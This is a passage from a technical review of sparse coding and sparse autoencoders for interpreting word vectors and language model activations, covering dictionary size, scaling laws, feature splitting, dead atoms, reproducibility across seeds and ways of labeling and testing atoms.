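In the shared dictionary, an atom has the same direction at every layer but a separate coefficient at each, so the method identifies a feature by its direction. A crosscoder gives each atom a separate direction at each layer but only one coefficient per token, so it identifies a feature by the tokens that activate it.

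The choice matters if features change direction as they pass through a network, and Lindsey and colleagues found that they do. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. Most atoms were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, which resembles the importance curves for BERT. The atoms' directions were more stable than expected by chance, but they drifted considerably, even across layers where the atom stayed strong. In a related experiment on the vectors before and after an MLP layer, the MLP seemed to pass on many features with the same meaning but a different direction, which may explain the drift.

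If features in BERT drift in the same way, some of the importance curves may be misleading. An atom with a fixed direction would seem to fade as its feature turned away from it, even if the network still represented the feature just as strongly. The dictionary might also contain several atoms for one feature, each covering a few layers. The curves alone don't show how often this happened. Crosscoders have the opposite weakness, because two distinct features would look like one if they were always active on the same tokens.

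Sharing atoms has a drawback in either case. Lindsey and colleagues compared their crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs, one for each layer. With the same total number of atoms, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, since it didn't need a new copy of an atom for every layer. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. It was clearly better at describing the whole network with few active atoms. They called these results preliminary.

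The same design can compare two models instead of two layers, which a dictionary with fixed directions can't easily do. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies it to snapshots of one model during training, because atoms from separately trained SAEs are hard to match up. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that atoms that exist in only one of the models tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings. This is a problem because people comparing two models most want to understand those atoms.

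### The same algorithm on different vectors

When the vectors and the algorithm both change, it's hard to tell which made the difference. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) applied the same algorithm to a language model's token embeddings, the static vectors it looks up before its first layer, and to the activations of its later layers. The algorithm was adapted from the method of Yun and colleagues, but it chooses atoms greedily instead of running FISTA.

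They first needed a way to measure sparsity. Counting non-zero coefficients was unreliable because a code can contain many tiny ones, so they divided the sparse coding objective by λ times the largest coefficient, averaged over the data. If the reconstruction is perfect and every active atom has the same coefficient, the result equals the number of active atoms. On artificial data, this measure closely tracked the true number of active atoms up to about 20.

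By this measure, the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and several other small models were far sparser than random Gaussian vectors. The atoms also separated a word's different meanings, much as they do in word2vec or GloVe vectors. In GPT-2's embeddings, the top three atoms for "season" stood for television series, the seasons of the year and lengths of time. Every layer of the four small BERT models tested was sparse too. The embeddings were generally the sparsest, the middle layers needed more atoms, and the last layers became sparser again.

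Sparse structure is therefore present both before and after a network uses context, and an old-style algorithm finds it in both cases. But this evidence is limited because Gaussian vectors have no structure, so almost any data with clusters would look sparse beside them. The comparison between layers is more informative. It suggests that activations in the middle of a network are harder to decompose than word vectors, regardless of the algorithm.

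Other researchers have kept the SAE and changed the vectors, as SPINE did with static word vectors. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Ye and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings of more than 420,000 abstracts from computer science and astronomy papers, with one vector for each abstract. The atoms represented research topics at various levels of detail, and changing an atom's coefficient in a search query shifted the results towards or away from its topic. An abstract's embedding is like a static word vector, and unlike an activation, in that no later layer processes it. The results suggest that SAEs can find readable atoms without a deep network above the vector, as the older methods had done for words.

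### Tokens in sequence

Activations also come in order, which words in a table do not. Both the SAE objective and the objective of Yun and colleagues add up a separate error and penalty for each token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, explain what this implies. In statistical terms, the penalty corresponds to the negative logarithm of a prior probability, and adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities:

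$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T) = P(a_1)\,P(a_2)\cdots P(a_T)$$

This is the formula for independent events. Before it is fitted to data, the method assumes that the code for one token is independent of the code for the next, and that the expected number of active atoms is the same throughout a text.

Lubana and colleagues found that, in language models, up to about 80% of the variance in a token's activation lay in directions already present in the activations of up to 100 preceding tokens. The activations also occupied more dimensions later in the text. An SAE that allows 50 atoms per token allows the same number for the 500th token as for the fifth, although the 500th has more context to represent.

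Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard SAEs, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts as much of the activation as possible from those of earlier tokens, and an SAE encoder codes what is left. Both parts share a dictionary, but only the second has to be sparse. On Gemma-2-2B activations from web text, the method had the same normalised reconstruction error as a BatchTopK SAE (0.139), but the codes contained different information. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and changed when a new event began. The BatchTopK SAE's codes grouped tokens mainly by word, so different occurrences of "and" had similar codes.

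Garden path sentences gave a similar result. In "The old man the boat", a reader first takes "man" for a noun and then has to reread it as a verb. When Lubana and colleagues grouped the words by the similarity of their codes, the groups from SAE codes matched the misleading reading, and the groups from the predictable part matched the correct one.

Some of this success comes from the design, because the predictable part is built from earlier activations, so neighbouring tokens will tend to have similar codes whatever the text is about. The predictable part is also harder to read as a short list of atoms because it isn't sparse. The criticism of the independence assumption still applies to a solver as much as to an encoder. It matters little for a vocabulary of static word vectors, whose rows have no natural order, but the assumption is less accurate for activations.

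### Changing the activation and watching the model

An activation has effects that a researcher can test. Cunningham and colleagues did this with sentences that mention two people, such as Alice and Bob, and break off just as Alice is handing something over. A model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on such a sentence and on a variant with a different name, such as "Vanessa" for "Bob", and computed the codes for both. Then they reran the original sentence, but changed the residual stream at one layer:

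$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar a_j - a_j)\,d_j$$

Here *F* is a chosen set of atoms, *d*ⱼ is the direction of atom *j*, and *a*ⱼ and *ā*ⱼ are its coefficients in the original and the variant. The edit gives the atoms in *F* their coefficients from the variant and leaves everything else unchanged. If these atoms carry the information about the name, the model should now predict "Vanessa".

At layer 11, changing a few SAE atoms brought the predictions closer to those for the variant than changing the same number of principal components did, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, so sparsity was responsible for at least some of it. But with the sparser dictionaries, even changing many atoms left the predictions further from the target. The edit can't transfer whatever the atoms fail to reconstruct, which can be a lot. In a separate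 test on the smaller Pythia-70M, replacing all the activations at layer 2 with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Cunningham and colleagues also removed single atoms. They found that one atom, which responds to certain apostrophes, helps the model predict "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Bricken and colleagues removed an atom that responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom is active. Removing the atom made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop. They also steered the model by setting the atom to its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the output changed to match the atom's label. Such effects are easier to trace in their one-layer model than in a deep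 one, where later layers can transform or cancel the change.

Researchers can test whether a network uses an atom by changing the atom and observing the model, which doesn't require an encoder. Yun and colleagues could have subtracted an atom from BERT's activations and measured how the model's predictions for hidden words changed. Their experiments instead changed the text and observed the atom, which shows what the atom responds to. Experiments that change the atom became possible once researchers decomposed activations, and they became common when people who wanted to explain a model's computation took up the method.

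### Sparse codes as input to classifiers

Before anyone intervened on a model, researchers judged sparse codes by how well they worked as input to other programs. Faruqui and colleagues compared theirs with the original dense vectors on seven tasks. One task was ranking pairs of words by similarity, and the other six were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, questions by type, newsgroup posts by topic (three tasks), and three-word noun phrases by structure. To classify texts, they averaged each text's word vectors and trained a logistic regression on the averages.

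| Dense vectors | Dimensions | Average score, dense | Average score, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Skip-gram (word2vec) | 300 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Global context | 50 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 68.1 | 74.8 |

Sparse codes raised scores by 4.2 points on average. They outperformed the original vectors on every classification task, for every type of vector. On word similarity, the score fell from 43.6 to 41.7 for skip-gram vectors and stayed about the same for multilingual ones. Short vectors improved the most. On question-type classification, for example, the multilingual vectors improved from 63.8% to 79.2%.

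The code probably improves scores because it gives a simple classifier more freedom. With dense vectors, the score of a text is the average of a linear score for each word. A linear score can't pick out a group of words in the middle of the space while rejecting those on either side, but a classifier using the code can give a high weight to an atom that only the middle group uses. Sparsity alone didn't help. When Faruqui and colleagues set the positive numbers in each dense vector to 1 and the rest to 0, the average score fell from 71.0 to 69.0, while their learned codes reached 75.2. They didn't try a more flexible classifier on the dense vectors, so some of the gain might have been possible without a dictionary.

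Ten years later, similar tests on language model activations did not favor the sparse codes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on more than 100 datasets, using either SAE codes or the dense activations. They chose conditions in which readable atoms ought to help, such as few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE codes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of dense methods did not consistently improve results. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes on dense activations detected harmful requests better than probes on SAE codes, especially for kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team lowered the priority of SAE research as a result.

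These findings don't contradict the 4.2-point gain, because the two tests used different kinds of dense vectors. An average of static vectors ignores word order and context, so a sparse code has a lot of room to improve on it. A large model's activation has already been through many layers of computation, and a linear classifier can often easily read properties such as sentiment or topic from it. The codes also discard different amounts of information. The GloVe codes of Faruqui and colleagues kept about 270 active atoms for a vector of 300 numbers. An SAE often keeps fewer than 100 for a vector of several thousand, and the probe can't use whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried several kinds of classifiers on the dense activations, which gave the SAE codes a stronger baseline to beat.

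In the experiment on "left", a single atom matched a fine-tuned BERT, which shows that the atom is a good detector. But a dense probe on the same activations might have done just as well, and Kantamneni and colleagues' newer findings suggest that it usually would.

In their 2026 position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that such tests measure the wrong thing. If you already know which concept you want to detect and have labelled examples, a dense probe is usually the better tool. They think SAEs are useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. They cite work that uses SAE atoms from text embeddings to generate hypotheses, for example about why some headlines attract more readers.

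Yun and colleagues gave much the same reason for using sparse coding in 2021. They argued that a probe can only confirm a structure its designer already had in mind, and offered their dictionary as a supplement to probes. The atom for unit conversions supports their case. Training a probe for that pattern would have been easy, but someone would first have had to suspect that BERT represented it.

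## How large the dictionaries and the training data are

The largest dictionary that Faruqui and colleagues reported in detail in 2015 had 3,000 atoms. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained one more than 10,000 times as large, with about 34 million atoms, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). The ratio of atoms to input dimensions, which measures how overcomplete a dictionary is, did not grow nearly as steadily.

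### Atoms, ratios and training vectors

| Work | Input dimensions | Atoms | Ratio | Training vectors | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 10 | one per word | 91% zeros |
| Faruqui and colleagues, global context | 50 | 500 | 10 | one per word | 98% zeros |
| Faruqui and colleagues, multilingual | 48 | 960 | 20 | one per word | 93% zeros |
| Arora and colleagues | 300 | about 2,000 | about 7 | about 67,000 | at most 5 active |
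| Subramanian and colleagues (SPINE) | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 15,000 | target of at most 15% active |
| Yun and colleagues | 768 | disputed | disputed | about 40 million | set by a penalty of 0.27 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 512 or 1,024 | varied | varied | 5 to 50 million | varied |
| Bricken and colleagues, main run | 512 | 4,096 | 8 | 8.2 billion | atoms typically active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer |
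| Bricken and colleagues, largest run | 512 | 131,072 | 256 | 8.2 billion | many atoms rarer still |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | unpublished | 16 million | unknown | 40 billion | fixed number active |
| Templeton and colleagues, largest run | unpublished | 34 million | unknown | unpublished | under 300 active |

The vocabulary size for Arora and colleagues is an estimate from their experiment with merged words, in which 60,000 words made up about 90% of the vocabulary.

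The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had fewer atoms per input dimension than any of the four dictionaries of Faruqui and colleagues. It had more atoms than their GloVe dictionary only because its input vectors were longer. Of its 4,096 atoms, 460 were dead or almost never active. Excluding those leaves 3,636 atoms for 512 dimensions, a ratio of about 7, which is close to that of Arora and colleagues' 2018 dictionary.

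In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues used dictionaries 10 times as large as the input for three sets of word vectors and 20 times as large for the multilingual ones. They considered only these two ratios when tuning their settings, which partly explains the tenfold figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the activation sizes of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't calculate the ratios of atoms to activation size for the two largest dictionaries. These ratios are probably very high. If Sonnet's activations had 10,000 numbers, its dictionary of 34 million atoms would have a ratio of 3,400.

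Individual dictionaries did not keep growing at this pace. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. The collection's largest dictionaries have about a million atoms, far fewer than Templeton and colleagues' largest. Gemma Scope 2 contains over a trillion weights in total because it covers many layers of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

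### How much data each atom gets

Bricken and colleagues trained on about 200 times as many activations as Yun and colleagues did. They ran their model on 40 million passages and took 250 tokens from each, for a pool of 10 billion activations. They found that more data made the atoms seem "sharper" and easier to interpret.

Yun and colleagues' data also had to cover several layers. According to credwood's informal note on adapting their code, *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, the code in practice collects activations from every other layer. If the 40 million activations were spread evenly, each of those layers contributed only about 6 million.

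Dividing the number of training vectors by the number of atoms gives a rough measure of how much evidence supports each atom. SPINE had 15 words per atom, and Arora and colleagues had about 33. Bricken and colleagues' main run had 2 million activations per atom, their largest had about 62,000, and Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 run had 2,500. SAE researchers had far more data per atom than the earlier researchers, but lost much of that advantage as they made their dictionaries larger.

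The advantage is also smaller than these figures suggest. Each word vector summarises thousands of uses of a word, while many activations are nearly identical, such as those for a common word in similar sentences. Even billions of tokens may include very few useful examples for training an atom that represents a rare pattern.

### Stored codes and encoder weights

For 100,000 words and 3,000 atoms, Faruqui and colleagues' method needs 300 million coefficients, or 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. The dictionary itself has only 900,000 numbers. For Bricken and colleagues' main run, the same approach would need trillions of coefficients, which would take up more than 130 terabytes.

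An encoder replaces the stored codes with a fixed number of weights. If there are *N* vectors of *n* numbers and *m* atoms, then

$$\text{stored codes} = mN, \qquad \text{encoder weights} = mn$$

The encoder is smaller than the stored codes whenever there are more vectors than dimensions. Even for the word vectors in this example, it would have been about 300 times smaller, but a gigabyte of codes was easy to store.

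SAEs become expensive in a different way, because both the encoder and the dictionary grow with the number of atoms. Bricken and colleagues considered an SAE for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 times as many atoms:

$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 20 \text{ billion weights}$$

That is for one layer. They also expected many atoms to be so rare that the SAE might need a substantial part of the language model's training text. They thought training the SAE could cost more than training the language model had.

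### Was the BERT dictionary overcomplete?

Yun and colleagues write that their method "typically" has more atoms than dimensions, "so that the representation is overcomplete", and they kept that sentence in the workshop version of June 2021. Bricken and colleagues, however, describe the result as an "undercomplete basis of features", which would mean fewer than 768 atoms.

The evidence doesn't settle whether this dictionary was overcomplete. The word "typically" describes the method in general, not this particular dictionary. The highest-numbered atom that Yun and colleagues discuss in their main text is 322, which is possible in either case. Two of the researchers, Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, had also worked on the earlier paper on word vectors, which argued for overcomplete coding. An overcomplete dictionary would therefore have been the natural choice, but this evidence is only circumstantial.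 The number of columns in the saved dictionary would settle the question, and any atom numbered above 768 would show that the dictionary was overcomplete.

Whether the 2021 dictionary was overcomplete, meaning that it had more atoms than dimensions, affects how much SAEs changed. A dictionary with fewer atoms than dimensions can't reconstruct the part of an activation that lies outside the span of its atoms, whatever solver is used. It also has too few atoms to give each feature its own direction if, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the network represents more features than it has dimensions. If Bricken and colleagues are right, the later work introduced overcomplete dictionaries for transformer activations as well as encoders; otherwise, researchers had already applied an overcomplete dictionary to a transformer in 2021. The dispute doesn't undermine the evidence for particular atoms,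 such as the one for the verb "left".

### What a larger dictionary improves

Faruqui and colleagues tested seven sizes for their GloVe codes, from 300 atoms to 6,000. The average score on their benchmark tasks rose steadily up to 3,000 atoms and then began to fall.

The score measured how well a classifier worked with the codes, and a longer code gives the classifier more weights to learn. The three newsgroup tasks each had fewer than 1,000 training documents, so a classifier with 6,000 weights can easily overfit, even if the larger dictionary describes the words better. The best-scoring dictionary size therefore does not establish the natural number of atoms in word vectors.

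Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries preserved more of the model's performance across the whole range of sizes they tried. They replaced the MLP activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions survived. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms preserved 79% of that contribution, and one of 131,072 atoms, trained with the same penalty, preserved 94.5%. Using 32 times as many atoms therefore reduced the missing share by about three quarters. They caution that these percentages probably make the reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline is a model with the whole layer's output set to zero.

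Each increase in dictionary size also added atoms for rarer things, active on fewer tokens than before, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that they hadn't exhausted the features of even a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues saw the same limit in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. It could list all the boroughs of London, but their dictionary of 34 million atoms covered only about 60% of them. The researchers found that a concept needs to be common enough in the training data to get its own atom, and that the required frequency falls as the dictionary grows.

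### Scaling laws

In 2023, Bricken et al. didn't know how the best ratio of atoms to dimensions would change for larger models, or how much more data they would need. They hoped to find scaling laws, which are formulas that are fitted to small training runs and predict the results of larger ones. Gao et al. and Templeton et al. each found such laws in 2024. Over the range they tested, the error fell roughly as a power of the training compute, so each reduction of the error by a given percentage required multiplying the compute by about the same factor.

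Gao and colleagues also measured how many tokens an SAE needs before its error stops improving. For GPT-4, with *m* atoms, they found approximately

$$\text{tokens} \propto m^{0.65}$$

Doubling the number of atoms therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about twice as much computation if the encoder scores every atom, so the total computation roughly triples. With each doubling, the number of tokens per atom falls by about a fifth. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue forever, because eventually an atom would get almost no examples to learn from.

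Valentin and colleagues took a theorem from classical sparse coding that requires much more data than the scaling law does, in proportion to the square of the number of atoms. The two results don't conflict, because the theorem is about recovering the true atoms and the scaling law is about when the reconstruction error levels off, which could happen while many atoms are still wrong.

Under the square law, ignoring constant factors, Arora and colleagues would need 4 million samples, but they had about 67,000 words. Bricken and colleagues would need 17 million for their main run, which had 8.2 billion activations, and 17 billion for their largest. Gao and colleagues would need 256 trillion for their largest SAE, over 6,000 times the number of activations they used. The constants could change the comparison a great deal, and the theorem assumes tidier data than real language data. But if the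 square law is roughly right, only the medium-sized dictionary from Bricken and colleagues' main run in 2023 had plenty of data.

Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model needs more atoms to reach the same reconstruction error, and that the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the SAE with 16 million atoms, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

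### How one atom becomes several

Feature splitting makes it hard to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 atoms, had one atom for base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 atoms had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

One of the three atoms from the split responded mainly to letters in base64 text, and another mainly to digits. This distinction helps the model because its tokenizer usually merges two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The third atom puzzled the researchers until they decoded the examples that activated it most strongly. Unlike the top examples for the other two atoms, these contained ordinary readable text converted to base64.

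Other atoms split by subject as the dictionaries grew. The smallest dictionary had an atom for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 atoms had one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and others for "the" in abstract algebra and in writing about gravitation. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred atoms that responded mainly to "the". Templeton and colleagues saw similar splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of 1 million atoms had one atom for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven.

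Bricken and colleagues found that several atoms in a dictionary of one size could both split and merge to form the atoms in the next size, so the splits don't form a strict tree.

The objective itself contributes to this. Suppose any of 10 common words can appear in a text on any of 10 subjects. A dictionary could have one atom for each word and one for each subject, 20 in total, and use two for each token. Or it could have 100 atoms, one for each combination, and use one for each token. If all atoms have length 1, and the word and subject atoms are perpendicular and each have a coefficient of 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the two separate atoms and about 1.41 for the single combined atom, as in the example of the diagonal atom in the plane. A dictionary with only 20 atoms has to use the separate words and subjects, but one with 100 can reduce the penalty by using the combinations.

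Bricken and colleagues accept that their penalty may have pushed too far toward atoms for combinations, but they think the model does use some of them. If it represented "the" and physics separately, its prediction for the next word would have to be a sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually appears in physics. An atom for the combination allows a sharper prediction. We can't tell these explanations apart by looking only at sparsity, since both lead to the same atoms.

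The size of the vocabulary sets a natural limit on a dictionary for word vectors. With one atom for every word, the dictionary could code each word with a single coefficient and no error, but it would only repeat the vocabulary. Activations have no such obvious limit, although Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries came closer to memorising text. One contained a series of atoms for the successive words of a standard phrase from software licences.

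Bricken and colleagues' smaller dictionaries contained many atoms that responded to every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. They first suspected a fault, because the model can recognise a single token without an MLP layer. But the atom for "P" was roughly an average of many atoms that appeared in larger dictionaries, which responded to "P" in different contexts and had different effects on the predicted next token.

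### Dead atoms

A dictionary can have fewer useful atoms than its size suggests. Of the 4,096 atoms in Bricken and colleagues' main run, 168 never activated on 100 million test tokens. Another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of these 292 were interpretable. The researchers think this rarely active group is a by-product of training, not a set of rare features of the model.

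Counting only dead atoms can therefore be misleading. In his replication, Neel Nanda found no dead atoms, but more than half of his atoms were in the very rare group. Almost all of those had nearly the same encoder weights, and one input activated 95% of them. He couldn't work out what they responded to.

Bricken and colleagues' method of restarting dead atoms lowered the overall loss and increased the number of atoms likely to be interpretable. It worked better than giving dead atoms new random weights, but restarting atoms too often made training fail. Bricken and colleagues list several things that affect how many atoms die, including a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, and repeated training data.

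The problem was worse at larger sizes. Templeton and colleagues counted an atom as dead if it was inactive on 10 million tokens:

| Atoms in the dictionary | Dead | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of atoms could die without measures to prevent it. With their measures, only 7% of the atoms in their 16-million-atom SAE were dead. That left about 15 million active atoms, more than in the dictionary with twice as many atoms in total.

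Iterative solvers should be less prone to dead atoms. They have no separate detector that can stop responding, so they can use an atom as soon as it helps to explain a vector. O'Neill and colleagues' solver had no dead atoms on GPT-2, but this is weak evidence because the solver probably hadn't finished.

### The same data, different atoms

If a dictionary describes features that exist in the network, training it again should give much the same atoms. Bricken and colleagues tested this more strictly by training a second transformer from a different random start, and then an SAE on its activations. For each atom in the main dictionary, they looked for the atom in the second dictionary whose activity was most similar across 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. They took this as evidence that the features "have some existence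 beyond individual models".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. SAEs with 131,072 atoms, trained on a feed-forward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their atoms across seeds.

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.72 means that a typical atom has a fairly similar partner, not an exact copy, whereas Paulo and Belrose classified each pair as the same or different. Their dictionary was also 32 times as large, so it had more ways to split the same features. They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those of Bricken and colleagues, were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's atoms as a useful way to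 divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also from 2025, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues added atoms from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they overlapped with existing atoms, and they worked only as replacements for those atoms. A larger dictionary therefore contains both new information and finer versions of atoms in the smaller one.

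They then tested whether the finer atoms were basic units by training a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the atoms of the first. Many atoms turned out to be combinations. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, divided into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. So an atom that looks like a single feature in a large dictionary can be a sum of several atoms in a smaller one, as expected from the argument about words and subjects.

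### Is there a correct number of atoms?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features. On this view, a smaller dictionary is still a valid summary, in which each atom covers a group of similar features. Researchers could start with a coarse dictionary and look at a finer one where they need more detail. The exact number of atoms would then matter less than it first seems.

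Some early results suggested that dictionaries stabilise as they grow. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* used mean maximum cosine similarity, which pairs each atom in one dictionary with the closest atom in another and averages the similarities. As the dictionaries grew, this average rose quickly and then levelled off. A plateau would be expected if the dictionaries were finding a fixed set of features, but it doesn't show that the set is complete. The average also doesn't distinguish a few very close matches from many moderate ones.

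The same work found that the original experiment had produced a misleading pattern across dictionary sizes because it divided the sparsity penalty by the number of atoms. Without the division, the same penalty worked for a broad range of sizes. When the penalty and the dictionary size change together, researchers can't tell which one changed the atoms.

The evidence from 2025 counts against the strong form of the conjecture. If larger dictionaries came closer to the ideal set, their atoms should become harder to break down, but Leask and colleagues could still divide many of them. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds should also become more similar as they grow, but Paulo and Belrose found large differences at 131,072 atoms. Too little data or imperfect training could explain some of this, so neither result proves that there is no ideal set.

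Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that some features are not single directions. If a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle, for example, a dictionary can cover the circle with 7 atoms, or 20, or 100, and each increase will reduce the error a little. No number is correct, because the circle is continuous. Feature splitting would then never stop, and researchers would have to choose a dictionary size to suit their purpose, as Faruqui and colleagues did when they picked the size that gave the best score on a word-similarity test.

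## How atoms are named and the names tested

In both sparse coding and SAEs, training produces a set of unnamed directions, or atoms, and someone then has to work out what each one responds to. Earlier researchers often tested atoms without naming them. SAE researchers have far more atoms, so they usually leave both the naming and the testing to a language model.

### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

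In a word intrusion test, a judge sees five words in random order. Four have the largest coefficients on one atom, and the fifth, the intruder, has a low coefficient on it. If the four words have something in common, the judge should be able to pick out the intruder. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 for topic models, which group words that tend to appear in the same documents. Murphy and colleagues applied it to sparse word vectors in 2012, and Faruqui and colleagues did the same in 2015. They chose each intruder from words in the bottom half of an atom's ranking that were also in the top 10% for some other atom. One of their items was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. A judge can spot it without deciding what the other four words have in common, so the test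 doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing labels. However, a correct answer doesn't show what the atom means.

For each of four sets of word vectors, the test used 25 dimensions from the original dense vectors and 25 from the sparse codes. Three judges answered all 100 items in each condition.

| | Dense vectors | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 61%, 53%, 56% | 71%, 70%, 72% |
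| Average accuracy | 57% | 71% |
| Agreement between judges | 70% | 77% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Faruqui and colleagues describe the rise from 57% to 71% in their text as a rise in agreement, but their table lists those figures as accuracy. Agreement rose only from 70% to 77%, and the higher accuracy probably explains most of that. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, and the values in the table are consistent with counting each answer only as right or wrong. Counted this way, two independent judges who are each right 57% of the time would agree on 51% of items, and two who are each right 71% of the time would agree on 59%.

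The sample also favours clear results, because the researchers chose the dimensions whose values varied most across the vocabulary. Two years later, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 dimensions at random for each condition and gave the questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers answered each question, and the majority's choice counted as the answer.

| Starting vectors | Original dimensions | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
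|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

SPINE's lead is too large to be sampling error. But the older method scored far below the 71% its inventors had reported, and the dense vectors fell just as sharply, from 57% to about 25%. Because both fell, the main cause is probably the test rather than the sparse codes. This test used randomly chosen dimensions and crowd workers as judges, and the word vectors were partly different.

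High agreement among the workers is poor evidence that an atom is coherent. On GloVe's original dimensions, at least two of the three workers chose the same word for 76% of the questions, when random guessing would give 52%. Yet the final answer was right only 23% of the time, so the workers often agreed on the wrong word. A word can look out of place for reasons unrelated to the atom, such as being the only name in the list.

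An intrusion test also covers very little of an atom's activity. SPINE's training allowed an atom to be active for roughly 15% of the vocabulary, or more than 2,000 words, but the test used only four. The test also favours narrow atoms. With 2,000 or more atoms, Subramanian and colleagues got more coherent groups of words, but the codes became much worse as input to classifiers.

Arora and colleagues gave graduate students the same police lineup test as the algorithm, so the students provided a baseline for the algorithm instead of grading the atoms.

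### Labels written by hand

The word intrusion test can't be applied directly to activations. The top four words for BERT's "left" atom would all be "left", so anyone could spot the intruder. A judge has to read whole passages to see what the atom responds to.

Yun and colleagues labeled atoms by hand after reading the passages that activated each one most strongly. If an atom represented one word, the label gave a part of speech and a short definition. Other atoms got a description such as "African names". The researchers then tested ten of the labels by counting how many of the atom's strongest examples matched the label.

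Some of the definitions don't quite fit the examples printed beside them, which shows how easily a label can sound more precise than the evidence for it. One atom is labeled as the noun "light", in the sense of what makes things visible, but one of its three examples is a "light-brown" Volkswagen. Another label defines "park" as a common first and last name, but its first example is the band Linkin Park.

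Counting matches tests whether an atom's strongest examples fit its label, but not whether the atom misses other text that fits. At layer 8, all 200 of the strongest examples for the "African names" atom fitted the label, but this doesn't show that the atom responds to most African names. A second atom might respond to the names it misses. To find such false negatives, you have to start from text that fits the label and check whether the atom is active. Yun and colleagues did this for "left", using the sentences from the Brown corpus.

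For atoms that respond to a script, Bricken and colleagues could check both whether an atom responds only to that script and whether it responds to all of it, because a program can recognise Hebrew letters, for example, from their character codes. When their Hebrew atom was strongly active, the text was nearly always Hebrew, so "Hebrew text" is a good description of what activates it. But the atom missed some Hebrew text, and the correlation between its activity and a computed measure of Hebrew text was only 0.55. Another atom, which responds to the first half of a Hebrew letter when the tokenizer has split the letter in two, may be part of the reason.

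They were also wary of looking only at the strongest examples, since many neurons seem to have one meaning at the top of their range and several lower down. They therefore divided each atom's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and judged examples from the whole range. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored atoms and neurons without knowing which were which, using these criteria:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
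- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the atom's effects on the predicted next token fit it (0 to 3)
- if some effects don't fit, whether they are clearly weaker than those that do (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3)

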